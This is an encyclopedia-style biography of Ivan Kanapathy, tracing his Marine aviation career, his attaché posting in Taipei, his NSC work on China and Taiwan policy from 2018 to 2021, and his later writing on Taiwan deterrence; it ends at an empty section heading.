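# Ivan Kanapathy: from Marine Corps officer to White House Asia policy

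## Marine aviator, China specialist and military attaché in Taipei

Ivan Kanapathy is a retired US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel who became senior director for Asia on the White House National Security Council (NSC) staff in January 2025. He had worked on China and Taiwan there from 2018 to 2021. Before that, he flew in fighter jets, trained as a China specialist, and served in Taipei from 2014 to 2017 as a military attaché, an officer who represents the defense department at a diplomatic mission.

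### The NSC staff, and why there is no embassy in Taipei

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947. The council is a committee of the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and a few others, but people in Washington usually use "the NSC" to mean its staff. The staff works under the national security adviser, and many of its members are diplomats, intelligence officers or serving military officers on loan from their agencies. They brief the president and run the interagency process, the meetings and papers through which departments such as State, Defense and Commerce work out a common policy. A director handles a few countries or one subject, while a senior director runs the office for a whole region or field. Beacon Global Strategies (2025), the Washington consulting firm that Kanapathy left for his present post, described the job as leading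 for the White House on East Asian security and coordinating policy among the departments.

After losing the Chinese civil war, the government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan in 1949, and for three decades Washington continued to recognize it as the government of all China. On January 1, 1979, President Jimmy Carter switched recognition to the People's Republic in Beijing. Because the United States no longer recognized the government in Taipei, it had to close its embassy there, and the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) took over the embassy's work. AIT is formally a private nonprofit corporation, but the State Department funds and directs it. It is organized much like an embassy, with a director, a deputy director and chiefs of economic, commercial and public diplomacy sections.

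Congress set the terms of the new relationship in the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979. Under the act, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The act does not promise that the United States would fight for Taiwan. A defense treaty that included such a promise lapsed at the start of 1980, and since then presidents have mostly chosen not to say whether they would defend the island, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The United States "acknowledges" Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it.

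Any officer posted to Taipei faces the practical question of how much military contact the act permits. Naval News, a trade publication, quoted General Eric M. Smith, the commandant of the Marine Corps, as interpreting the act to cover equipment and other services that would help prevent unification by force. Naval News also noted that the act does not bar Americans from advising Taiwan's defense ministry.

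### In the back seat of the F/A-18

Most of the public information about Kanapathy's military career comes from short biographies on the websites of organizations that employed or hosted him. These biographies do little to corroborate one another. For instance, the Federalist Society's *Ivan Kanapathy* matches the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Ivan Kanapathy* almost word for word, so the two count as one source. The only other sources are a few military records from 2011.

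Kanapathy earned a bachelor's degree in physics and economics at Carnegie Mellon University and became a naval flight officer, a Navy or Marine aviator who operates an aircraft's weapons and sensors but does not pilot it. No biography gives a date for his degree or commission. He flew in the F/A-18 Hornet, which the Marine Corps used in both a single-seat version and a two-seat version, the F/A-18D, with the second seat behind the pilot. *We've Been Hit*, an Air & Space Magazine account of a Marine squadron in the 1991 Gulf War, describes how the person in the second seat took over some of the pilot's tasks and helped look for the enemy.

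Beacon Global Strategies' *Ivan Kanapathy* gives the fullest account of his flying record, listing 2,500 flight hours, five deployments to the Middle East and the Western Pacific, and three years as an F/A-18 instructor at the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as TOPGUN. The school teaches advanced tactics to experienced crews, who then return to teach their own squadrons. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments describes his role there as "weapons officer and tactics instructor", which is probably the same job.

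Beacon also lists him as a qualified Marine aviation weapons and tactics instructor, the Marine Corps' counterpart to TOPGUN training, and as an instructor in airborne forward air control. Airborne forward air controllers direct other aircraft's strikes from the air when friendly troops are close to the target. He holds the Air Medal and a Navy and Marine Corps Commendation Medal with the "V" device for combat. None of the biographies names the campaign in which he earned them.

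These details come from Kanapathy's own account. The 2011 records confirm that he served in an F/A-18 squadron and had been to the Pacific before, but they do not cover his flight hours, medals or TOPGUN. Nothing contradicts his account, and it is specific enough that other aviators could easily catch a false entry.

### How the Marine Corps makes a China specialist

A foreign area officer is a military officer trained in the language and politics of one region for diplomatic and policy posts. The Marine Corps selects these officers through two tracks. On the "experience track," a panel gives the specialty to officers who already have the language and regional knowledge. The Corps announced the results of one such quarterly panel in 2011. On the study track, officers apply, and those selected spend several years in full-time education.

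Kanapathy took the study track. According to Beacon, selection was competitive, and he attended graduate school and language school before his time in Asia. Both schools are in Monterey, California. At the Naval Postgraduate School, a university the Navy runs for officers, he earned a master's degree with distinction. At the Defense Language Institute, he earned an associate degree and a diploma in Mandarin with highest honors. The institute puts Mandarin in its hardest group of languages for English speakers and teaches the basic course full time for about 64 weeks. The master's would have taken another year or more, so to be in China by 2008 he must have begun around 2005 or 2006, though this is an estimate and not a documented date.

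His biographies disagree on the subject of his master's degree. Beacon and the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments list it as "East Asia security studies", while the 21st Century China Center's *Ivan Kanapathy*, on the University of California San Diego website, lists it as "Indo-Pacific security". The first is more likely to be the wording on the diploma, because "Indo-Pacific" became standard in official American usage only about a decade later. None mentions a thesis.

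The last stage was the region itself, and here the accounts differ a little more:

| Biography | Length | What he did | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Global Strategies | 14 months | Conducted research | China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
| Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments | A year | Studied in Beijing and traveled | China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia |
| 21st Century China Center | "Yearlong", in 2008 and 2009 | Traveled on a study fellowship | China |

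These are probably three descriptions of one stay. Fourteen months could be rounded down to a year, and a stay of either length could span parts of 2008 and 2009. "Research" is the vaguer description. Marine officers at this stage of the program typically take more language classes and travel widely in the region, which fits the account that has him based in Beijing better than it fits a research project. His biographies don't mention any published findings.

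This kind of training gives an officer long exposure to a country that few American service members see from the inside. It does not make him a scholar of that country, and a year is short compared with the careers of academic China specialists or diplomats who return for repeated postings. Kanapathy stood out because he combined working Mandarin with knowledge of how air forces fight.

### Back to the squadron, then the Pentagon

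After China, Kanapathy returned to jet aviation because Marines who become foreign area officers keep their original specialty and move between the two roles, unlike US Army officers, who leave their old branch permanently.

Kanapathy's time with Marine Fighter Attack Squadron 225 (VMFA-225), from Miramar, California, is the one part of his military career with good outside evidence. *Hornets nest in 'Draggins'' lair* (Armstrong, 2011), an Air Force news story, places him at Osan Air Base in South Korea in early February 2011, when he was a major and a maintenance officer in the squadron. Maintenance officers are responsible for keeping a squadron's aircraft fit to fly, and in the Marine Corps aviators hold such jobs as well as flying. Armstrong's two-minute video, *Interview Maj Ivan Kanapathy* (2011), gives the same rank and squadron. The 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing's *Marine Fighter Attack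 Squadron 225* says the unit had flown the two-seat F/A-18D since 1991, which is consistent with his role in the seat behind the pilot.

The squadron was on a six-month rotation. Units on these rotations go to the Marine air station at Iwakuni, Japan, and travel from there around the Pacific for a few weeks at a time, according to a photo caption by Chavez in *Marine Fighter Attack Squadron 225 at Osan Air Base*. At Osan, the Marines spent three weeks practicing close air support (strikes in support of ground troops) with an Air Force A-10 attack squadron. Kanapathy told Armstrong that a few of the differences between the two services were philosophical but most were tactical, involving how the aircraft perform, what they carry and how they attack. In December, the squadron had trained with F-15s during about a month at Kadena, Japan. It was Kanapathy's third time visiting bases in the Pacific,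 which is consistent with five deployments split between the Pacific and the Middle East but doesn't confirm the total.

He rose to lieutenant colonel later in 2011, most likely in August or September. The U.S. Marine Corps issued its promotion message for those two months on July 27. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Lt. Col. (ret.) Ivan Kanapathy* confirms that he retired at that rank. (The same page credits him with holding the Freeman Chair in China Studies at a Washington think tank, which is wrong. He was a non-resident associate of the program that carries that name.)

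At some point after his China studies, he moved to the Pentagon, where, according to Beacon Global Strategies, he "led the development and implementation" of the Marine Corps' strategy and policies for security cooperation worldwide. Security cooperation aims to make other countries' forces more capable and better able to operate alongside American ones. Beacon lists arms sales, training, advising and cooperation with industry among its methods. Policy officers in this field help decide which partners get the service's limited supply of trainers and advisers, and for what purpose.

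No biography gives the dates of this job, his title or his office. He probably held it between the end of the Pacific deployment in 2011 and his arrival in Taipei in 2014, because the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments places it, like his China studies, "earlier in his career" than AIT. Without a title or office, it is hard to judge how much authority "led" implies. It may mean only that he ran the subject from day to day, as lieutenant colonels at a service headquarters often do, drafting the policy and getting other offices' agreement before a general signed it. Either way, the work was good preparation for Taiwan, where arms sales, training and advice make up most of what the United States can openly offer.

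### Attaché in Taipei, 2014 to 2017

Military attachés advise the ambassador on defense, serve as the host military's regular point of contact, and report home on what they see and hear. This reporting is intelligence work, done openly and with the host's knowledge. For example, according to a CV on the U.S. Naval War College's website, one officer who served as assistant naval attaché in Beijing from 2009 to 2012 advised the ambassador, dealt directly with China's defense ministry and navy, wrote reports on Chinese military developments, and managed high-level exchange visits.

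An attaché in Taipei does more to help the host's military and less to watch it than one in Beijing, because Taiwan is a partner that the United States arms. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is also not officially a diplomatic mission. Until 2005, Washington sent only civilians and retired officers to do military work there, to keep the relationship unofficial. Since then, serving officers like Kanapathy have filled such posts.

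His biographies describe the job in slightly different terms. Beacon Global Strategies says he represented "US interests" and advised top American and Taiwanese officials on military and security issues across the Taiwan Strait. The 21st Century China Center says more specifically that he represented the Defense Department and that the American official he advised was the chief of mission. At AIT that is the director, a post Christopher Marut held until 2015, followed by Kin Moy. The title of military attaché appears in Beacon's text and in *Ivan Kanapathy*, a short biography on the website of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Other biographies say only that he "worked at" AIT.

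Beacon adds that he worked closely with US Indo-Pacific Command (called Pacific Command until 2018), the headquarters in Hawaii that would direct American forces in a war over Taiwan. He was involved in "informing and shaping" contingency plans and "key leader engagements", which are meetings between senior figures on the two sides. An attaché can tell the planners things they cannot easily learn in Hawaii, such as how ready Taiwan's units are or what particular commanders would do in the first hours of a crisis. The meetings needed some care because State Department rules at the time generally kept serving American generals and admirals from visiting Taiwan. A lieutenant colonel who lived in Taipei and spoke Mandarin may well have handled more of the relationship than his rank would suggest. The plans are secret, and the only source for how far he shaped them is his employer's biography.

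During Kanapathy's posting, in May 2016, Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party succeeded Ma Ying-jeou as Taiwan's president. Beijing, which distrusted her party's leanings toward independence, soon cut off official contact with her government. Washington announced arms packages for Taiwan in December 2015 and June 2017, worth about $1.8 billion and $1.4 billion. An attaché would normally have reported on the first and taken some part in the talks around the second, but no public source documents what Kanapathy achieved in Taipei or ties him to a particular decision, meeting or sale. The posting itself is hardly in doubt, since institutions that follow Taiwan closely have repeated it for years.

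He left Taipei in 2017 and joined the NSC staff in March 2018.

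## China and Taiwan director at the National Security Council, 2018 to 2021

Kanapathy served on the NSC staff as director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia and as deputy senior director for Asian affairs. The director job can lead to higher ones. Evan Medeiros took it in 2009 and later became President Obama's senior director for Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Evan S. Medeiros*. When Kanapathy arrived in March 2018, the senior director was Matt Pottinger, a former China correspondent who had joined the Marines at 31. Kanapathy served under four national security advisers: H.R. McMaster for a few weeks, then John Bolton, Robert O'Brien and, once President Biden took office, Jake Sullivan.

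### How an NSC director works

A director influences policy mostly by writing the papers that more senior officials debate, since he cannot give orders to a department. If Taiwan asks to buy coastal defense missiles, for example, the director starts with a short paper that lays out the question and a few options. State, Defense and the intelligence agencies comment on the draft, and he revises it until they agree, or at least agree on what their differences are.

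Assistant secretaries from the departments then hold the first formal meeting, which the senior director usually chairs. Anything they cannot settle goes to the deputy secretaries, then to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. For each round, the director writes the agenda and the discussion paper, and afterward a summary of what the group decided and what each department has to do. Writing the summary gives him some power, because the departments work from it.

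He also prepares the president and the national security adviser for calls and meetings with foreigners, using a memo with background, talking points and a guess at what the other side will raise. He often listens in and takes notes. The best-known example is Alexander Vindman, an Army lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, who was listening when President Trump telephoned Ukraine's president in 2019. Vindman reported his alarm to his superiors, and the episode led to Trump's first impeachment (Miller and Madhani, 2025, *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council detailees as it reviews staffing*).

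The director's last step is to follow up, because departments miss deadlines or quietly drop decisions they opposed. He keeps calling them and goes to his senior director when something stalls. With an arms sale, he also has to consider timing, since an announcement in the week of a summit with China's president would be awkward.

A deputy senior director drafts less and manages more than a director. He edits the other directors' papers, stands in for the senior director at meetings and has to know the whole region, including Japan, the Koreas and Southeast Asia. The date of Kanapathy's promotion is unknown. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and Beacon Global Strategies both give one span for the two posts, March 2018 to July 2021. He was presumably director first, because that is the junior rank, and he may have kept the China work after his promotion. Beacon lists his subjects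 as diplomatic, military, cyber, health, technology and investment matters. Health is an unusual subject for a China desk and probably reflects the pandemic.

### The policies of 2018 to 2021

Trump approved the main guidance, the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Framework for the Indo-Pacific* (2021), in February 2018, a month before Kanapathy joined. The ten-page paper was due to stay secret until the end of 2042, but O'Brien declassified it on January 5, 2021, and the White House published it a week later.

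Its stated problem was how to keep American "strategic primacy" in the region and stop China from setting up "new, illiberal spheres of influence". Officials assumed that China would take increasingly assertive steps to compel unification with Taiwan. They wanted Taiwan to develop an asymmetric defense, which generally means many small, mobile weapons, such as missiles and mines, in place of a fleet to match China's. The American military was to be able to do three things in a war:

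- deny China lasting control of the air and sea inside the "first island chain", which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines
- defend the places along that chain, Taiwan included
- dominate everywhere outside it

Because this was an instruction to planners rather than a promise to Taiwan, it left strategic ambiguity in place. On technology, officials expected China to seek dominance in artificial intelligence and genetics. They proposed screening more Chinese investment and working with allies to prevent China from acquiring military and strategic capabilities.

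Axios' *Newly declassified report lays out U.S. strategy in Asia* (2021) found that the administration had "hewed closely" to several of these objectives. O'Brien's statement on the release (White House, 2021) also listed later papers that the framework had guided. One was the White House's *United States Strategic Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2020), a public report that Trump sent to Congress in May 2020 under the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act.

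According to the 2020 report, American policy since 1979 had largely rested on a hope that engagement would open China's economy and politics, and this had failed. The administration would now compete, with "a tolerance of greater bilateral friction". It aimed to make American institutions and alliances more resilient, and to compel Beijing to stop or reduce actions that harmed vital interests. It said it did not seek to contain China's development or change its system of government. Much of the report lists steps already taken, including tariffs, tighter investment screening and export control rules updated with China's military in mind. On Taiwan, the White House kept to the existing "One China" policy but argued that China's military buildup obliged the United States to keep arming the island.

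That argument relied on a 1982 document. In August of that year, the United States told Beijing in a joint communiqué that it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. President Reagan privately gave Taipei what became known as the Six Assurances, which said that the United States had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, consult Beijing about them, mediate, revise the Taiwan Relations Act or take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and that it would never press Taiwan to negotiate. Reagan also wrote a memo making any reduction in sales conditional on China's commitment to a peaceful solution.

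Versions of the assurances had circulated for decades, but the exact text was classified. In one of his last acts in office, Bolton declassified Reagan's memo on August 30, 2019, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan's Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan*. Two State Department cables were declassified on July 16, 2020, and AIT posted them on August 31, according to Chen and Lim (2020). David Stilwell, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, presented the releases as a way to resist Beijing's efforts to shrink Taiwan's international space.

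The cables were partly bad news for Taiwan's supporters. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2020) points out that members of Congress had for years cited an assurance that Washington would never formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over the island. Reagan had actually only declined to take a position on the question.

By the White House's count, the United States approved more than $10 billion in arms sales to Taiwan in 2019, about three times the combined value of the two packages from Kanapathy's years in Taipei. Most of the money was for 66 F-16 fighters, and most of the rest was for 108 Abrams tanks. Neither obviously fits the asymmetric defense in the framework. The mobile rocket launchers and coastal Harpoon missiles that Washington approved in late 2020 fit it much better.

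The technology restrictions began in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had broken a sanctions settlement. Trump had the ban lifted within three months. In May 2019 Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, the list of foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a license. It added Chinese surveillance and AI companies that October and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. Kanapathy later told the New York Times that the list was fairly easy to evade. In 2020 Commerce also began to require licenses for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with certain American technology.

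In his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023), Kanapathy wrote that the US government "privately coordinated" with the Netherlands and Japan in 2019 and 2020 to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The equipment included extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Kanapathy did not claim a personal role in the coordination.

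Kanapathy's name does not appear in the policy documents or in the accounts of how they came about. The table's column on the Asia office is based partly on how the NSC staff normally divides its work.

| Policy | Asia office's responsibility | Who is named | What one can infer about Kanapathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific framework, 2018 | Writing it, then holding departments to it | Trump, Pottinger, O'Brien | Arrived too late to write it; worked to carry it out |
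| Strategic approach to China, 2020 | Compiling the report and clearing it with departments | Trump | Probably drafted or edited a good part of it |
| Reagan memo and cables, 2019 and 2020 | Advising Bolton on the memo; reviewing State's plan for the cables | Bolton, Stilwell | Probably worked on the memo; his part in the cables is less clear |
| Arms sales to Taiwan | Settling disputes between State and Defense, and timing | Nobody below the president | Almost certainly handled them, given his portfolio and his years in Taipei |
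| Technology restrictions | Giving the China view; Commerce wrote the rules | Kanapathy, only as a later witness | Took some part, of unknown size |

### Did he "shepherd" the shift on China?

Kanapathy's biography at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments credits him with "shepherding" the most comprehensive and significant shift in US policy toward China in four decades. The Federalist Society, which carries the same biography, notes that such texts usually come from the person described, so this is probably his own description of his work. The phrase does not appear in Beacon's biography or in the short one at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

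Few seriously dispute that a large shift took place. Even Paal (2020), a critic and former director of the American Institute in Taiwan, wrote in *Taiwan Has Become A Critical Part Of Donald Trump's Anti-China Strategy* that Trump appeared to be dismantling the engagement policy of seven administrations. Paal thought the motive in 2020 was to deflect blame for the pandemic.

The credit usually goes to others, above all Pottinger. McMaster said that Pottinger "conceptualized and drove" the most important shift in US foreign policy since the Cold War. The quotation comes from The Marathon Initiative's *Matt Pottinger*, which is also a promotional biography, but independent reporting supports it. A journalist at The Wire China described Pottinger's role in the break with engagement as crucial and behind the scenes, and the Washington Examiner's *Declassified Trump strategy aimed to challenge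 China, strengthen India, and defend Taiwan* treated him as the framework's author. David Feith, who worked on Asia at the State Department, stressed Trump's own views on trade in an interview that the Hudson Institute republished. In the Hoover Institution's *Inside Trump's China Policy* (2026), Miles Yu, a China adviser at State, described his own part in the policy.

None of these accounts mentions Kanapathy, but the omission matters less because directors work anonymously and McMaster left within weeks of his arrival. The timing is a bigger problem for any strong version of the claim, because the shift began before Kanapathy arrived. Trump issued his National Security Strategy, which called engagement a failure, in December 2017, and the framework followed two months later.

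But "shepherding" is a fair word for getting a policy through the departments after someone else has set its direction, and much of that work was done in 2019 and 2020, when Kanapathy was on the staff. Pottinger evidently thought well of him, since he later had Kanapathy write two chapters of a book on defending Taiwan. It is believable that Kanapathy shepherded the policy in this limited sense, though the claim still rests on his word and his job title.

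### Staying on under Biden

Political appointees normally leave the White House with their president. Miller and Madhani report that staff on loan, known as detailees, usually serve one to two years and commonly stay on even when the presidency changes parties, because they know the files. Kanapathy stayed for three years and four months, the last six months under Biden. Another career official, the CIA analyst Jonathan Czin, became a director for China in 2021, according to Brookings' *Jonathan Czin* (2024). This continuity of staff did not last in 2025, when the administration fired everyone under Kanapathy, according to the Taipei Times (2025), citing the Financial Times.

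Kanapathy's work in those six months is undocumented, but one policy in his field continued through the handover. In July 2020 the American and Australian foreign and defense ministers issued a joint statement calling for a peaceful resolution between China and Taiwan. Kanapathy testified that such language was "quite novel" in a joint statement with another country. In the first half of 2021, while Kanapathy was still on the staff, Biden put similar language into statements with Japan and South Korea, and then the G7 adopted it.

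He has generally stressed continuity between administrations. In CSIS's podcast interview *Trump's Indo-Pacific Strategy*, he expected the second Trump administration to keep many of Biden's objectives in Asia. In his testimony, he treated Biden's October 2022 chip controls as an extension of earlier controls, using a type of rule that Washington had first tried on Huawei. Sullivan partly agreed. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he called the block on lithography machines "quite important" but thought the Trump administration had damaged credibility with allies and paid too little attention to technology. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) also found a difference in manner, with Biden's team trying to pair competition with restraint.

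There is also no public date for Kanapathy's retirement from the Marine Corps. Beacon describes him as a career military officer until he joined the firm in November 2021, and lists among his decorations the Defense Superior Service Medal, which goes only to members of the armed forces. This suggests that he was on active duty at the White House and retired between July and November 2021. He may have retired earlier, though. Marine officers usually make lieutenant colonel after about 16 years, so he could probably have retired on a pension by 2017, and he could have received the medal for his work in Taipei.

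## Consulting, think tanks and published views, 2021 to 2025

Kanapathy worked at Beacon Global Strategies from November 2021, four months after he left the White House, until January 2025. Most of his published policy writing dates from those three years. He wrote mainly about Taiwan and less about export controls, and he wrote only a few sentences about artificial intelligence.

### One job and three affiliations

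At Beacon Global Strategies, Kanapathy supported the Indo-Pacific practice and led the Taiwan Analysis Center. The firm called him a senior vice president when it announced his departure. He may have joined at that rank, because the U.S. Chamber of Commerce already listed him as one on a speaker page that appears to date from 2022.

He also had three part-time affiliations, listed in his witness biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), he was a non-resident senior associate of the China program, which is called the Freeman Chair in China Studies. He was also a non-resident senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and taught Asian Studies at Georgetown University as an adjunct professor.

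The Global Taiwan Institute and Commissioner Aaron Friedberg both mistakenly described Kanapathy as the holder of the Freeman Chair. When Kanapathy testified in June 2023, Friedberg introduced him as "Senior Associate and Freeman Chair in China Studies", according to the commission's *June 15, 2023 Hearing Transcript*. The commission's hearing page, *Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), gives the correct title. The mistake is easy to make because CSIS uses the name "Freeman Chair" for both its China program and the person who runs it, who in those years was Jude Blanchette.

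Firms like Beacon sell advice on how governments are likely to act. A chip equipment maker, for example, might pay a monthly fee for former officials' views on which rule the Commerce Department is likely to write next, how it would affect particular products and how Beijing might retaliate. An arms maker might ask what Taiwan plans to buy, and an investor might ask how likely a blockade is. This work isn't lobbying as long as the advisers don't contact officials on a client's behalf, so the firms rarely have to name their clients.

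An adviser who publishes arguments for faster arms deliveries to Taiwan may have clients who would profit from those deliveries, and readers can't check. Nothing public shows that a client influenced what Kanapathy wrote, and his views stayed close to the policies he had worked on in government.

However, Kanapathy did not name Beacon in his testimony. He told the commission that his views were personal and did not represent his "employers or affiliated institutions", and he signed as a Georgetown adjunct and former NSC official. His witness biography omits Beacon too. He probably broke no rule, since House committees require private witnesses to disclose government money but not clients, and the commission is not a House committee. He also appeared under Beacon's name elsewhere. But the omission mattered for the part of his testimony about which companies were getting export licenses. Critics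 later used his Beacon ties against him.

### Against a written guarantee for Taiwan

Two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kanapathy published "Taiwan Doesn't Need a Formal U.S. Security Guarantee" in Foreign Policy. Several prominent politicians and analysts wanted Washington to replace strategic ambiguity with "strategic clarity", a public promise to defend the island. Kanapathy objected that any such promise would come with conditions, and that setting geographic and political limits "would invite China to exploit those very seams" (quoted in Crabtree, 2024, *America's Strategy of Ambiguity Is Ending Now*).

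The 1954 defense treaty, for example, left a geographic gap because it covered Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but not automatically the small islands that Taipei held along the Chinese coast. Within weeks of the signing, Chinese forces captured one of them, Yijiangshan, and the United States did not fight for it. Taiwan still governs Kinmen and Matsu, which lie within sight of the mainland. A president drafting a new guarantee would have to risk a war over them or tell Beijing that it could take them.

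The usual political condition is that Taiwan must not declare independence. David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations defended a pledge with this condition in an interview with Pak (2026), *David Sacks Interview*. But the two sides of the strait don't agree on what would violate it. After her re-election in 2020, President Tsai said that Taiwan was already an independent country and didn't need to declare independence. Beijing could therefore say at any time that Taiwan had violated the condition, and Washington would have to argue the point during a crisis.

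The strongest reply came the same month from Japan's former prime minister, Abe (2022), in *US Taiwan Strategic Ambiguity Must End*. Abe concluded from Ukraine that an aggressor must have no room for doubt, and he wanted Washington to state that it would defend Taiwan against invasion. Crabtree adds that ambiguity has a weakness similar to the one Kanapathy found in guarantees, since China may probe to find the red lines. Kanapathy showed that a guarantee would have gaps but did not show that ambiguity has fewer.

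His own later writing also weakens the case for ambiguity. Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* explains that the policy was a compromise meant to buy time for a peaceful settlement. By mid-2022, Kanapathy was calling a negotiated settlement "quixotic", and if he was right, there was little reason left to buy time for one.

### "Comprehensive deterrence"

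He made that remark in *The Collapse of One China*, a CSIS brief that contains his fullest argument on Taiwan. He wrote that peace had depended for four decades on overlapping "One China" policies in Taipei, Beijing and Washington, and that the overlap was disappearing. Each generation of Taiwanese felt less Chinese than the last. The Kuomintang, the party friendlier to Beijing, had lost two national elections and risked irrelevance, which would leave Xi Jinping without a partner for peaceful unification just as his military was becoming able to invade. Kanapathy also thought Washington had made war more likely by putting off military help for Taiwan for 20 years to avoid provoking Beijing.

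The prediction about the Kuomintang now looks wrong. Although the party lost the presidency again in January 2024, it won more seats in the legislature than any other.

Kanapathy assumed that Xi would weigh the risk that an invasion would fail against what it would cost him even if it succeeded. Weapons would raise the risk. To raise the expected cost, he wanted Washington to signal its resolve in four ways:

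- remind the world constantly that Beijing had promised in 1982 to strive for a peaceful solution, and demand that it repeal its 2005 law authorizing force
- publicize American training of Taiwanese troops
- have President Biden authorize financial, trade and immigration restrictions in advance, to take effect if China attacked
- consult Congress so that the president had the tools he needed before a crisis

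This approach would make Washington's position clear through its actions, without the written promise he had opposed in April. He noted that Washington had already crossed several of Beijing's supposed red lines "with no direct consequences", for instance by stationing Marine guards in Taipei and selling advanced fighters. That confidence looked premature by August 2022, when China responded to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei by firing ballistic missiles into the waters around Taiwan, some of them over the island.

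Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen made the main case against this approach in Foreign Affairs in late 2023. They argued that threats deter Beijing only if it also believes that it will not lose Taiwan for good by holding back. Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) replied in *Scared Strait*, much as Kanapathy would have, that Xi is determined to control Taiwan and that concessions would only encourage him.

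The disagreement is about whether Xi would tolerate the status quo if he thought it would last. Kanapathy assumed Xi would not. Yet in Kanapathy's own account, Xi turns to force because he loses hope of peaceful unification, and assurances are meant to keep that hope alive.

Kanapathy favored giving Taiwan large numbers of truck-mounted anti-ship missiles and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles to stop China from gaining a "lodgment", a captured port or airfield through which more troops could land. Lohman (2022), then director of the Heritage Foundation's Asian Studies Center, objected to holding Taiwan to American ideas about what it should buy. He argued that without a guarantee of American defense, the Taiwanese should get what they think they need in case the United States does not come. His argument is a real difficulty for Kanapathy, who wanted Taiwan to plan around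 denying a landing but would not give it a guarantee in return.

In the brief, he also credited O'Brien with declassifying and releasing the Six Assurances in 2020, which suggests that the NSC staff had more to do with it than the State Department's announcement implied. He thought the release had "effectively" invalidated President Clinton's 1998 statement that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. That overstates its effect, since Biden's officials continued to say the same thing.

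He was just as skeptical of talks with Beijing. In October 2023, after the Biden administration resumed high-level economic dialogues, he told Reuters that they were "a win for China", which was still stonewalling on military risk reduction, cyber theft and human rights. Six weeks later, Xi agreed to restore talks between the two militaries. The administration could fairly credit engagement for that agreement, though it did not limit what China's forces could do.

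### What allies and sanctions can add

Kanapathy was also a member of a Council on Foreign Relations task force on Taiwan. Its June 2023 report, *U.S.-Taiwan Relations in a New Era*, concluded that American policy had to change to deal with a China that was more capable, more assertive and more willing to take risks. Task force members endorse the general thrust of a report but not necessarily every line, so its detailed recommendations are weak evidence of his own views.

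That month he and Sacks published "What It Will Take to Deter China in the Taiwan Strait" in Foreign Affairs. They differed over a formal guarantee but agreed about military preparation. They wrote that China might soon believe it could hold off American forces if they fought alone, but that facing Japan and Australia as well "would be a different matter". They wanted a Taiwan conflict to become a major priority for the alliances, especially the one with Japan, and to drive decisions about basing, planning and exercises. An encyclopedia entry on Kanapathy quotes their conclusion that avoiding war is "relatively easy" but doing so while protecting American interests in the strait is very hard.

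The obvious weakness in Kanapathy's argument is that the allies might not fight. Responsible Statecraft (2022) pointed out that no country in the region had officially committed to joining a war over Taiwan, and that all of them would rather someone else prevented one. In his CSIS brief, Kanapathy had relied on remarks by a Japanese deputy prime minister and an Australian defense minister, which did not bind their governments. His case grew stronger in November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Japan's parliament that an attack on Taiwan could allow Japan to use force. But Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* still describes allied contributions as unclear and warns that the United States might have to fight alone.

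Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, objects to the deployments themselves. It draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who distinguished two ways to make a threat believable. A leader can tie his hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or he can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a base. Kanapathy rejected a formal promise and leaned toward sunk costs. Defense Priorities replies that American bases in the region would be vulnerable in a war and give neighboring countries a reason to leave deterrence to Washington.

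In his testimony to the commission on June 15, 2023, Kanapathy applied the same thinking to Europe. He wrote that Western Europe saw China about as Washington had in 2016 or 2017, and that its governments were unlikely to send forces to a war in the Pacific. But he wanted them to build closer diplomatic, economic and military ties with Taiwan to give Xi more to consider. Janka Oertel of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who testified beside him, thought he underrated how fast Europe was moving. They argued over Huawei, whose equipment made up more than half of Germany's 5G network. Kanapathy took this as proof that Germany would not make hard decisions. Oertel blamed corporate inertia and lobbying, and expected the problem to be gone within two years. In July 2024 Germany ordered the removal of Huawei's parts, but set deadlines of 2026 and 2029.

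Under questioning, he also wondered "whether a threat of sanctions even matters", though he had promoted that idea a year earlier. If a war over Taiwan would wreck the world economy anyway, he said, a Chinese leader who started one would already have accepted that damage. He preferred "hard deterrence", meaning military force. Veerle Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies disagreed. She said Beijing had noticed private companies leaving Russia, and its worry about export controls showed that it did care about economic harm.

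He told the commission that Congress should give Taiwan grants to buy arms and, because American factories had backlogs, let it spend the money on European weapons if they would arrive sooner. He wanted Ukraine to win decisively. After that, he said, Washington should look hard at how much it spends on European security when it could spend that money in the Pacific.

### Invasion, blockade and the gray zone

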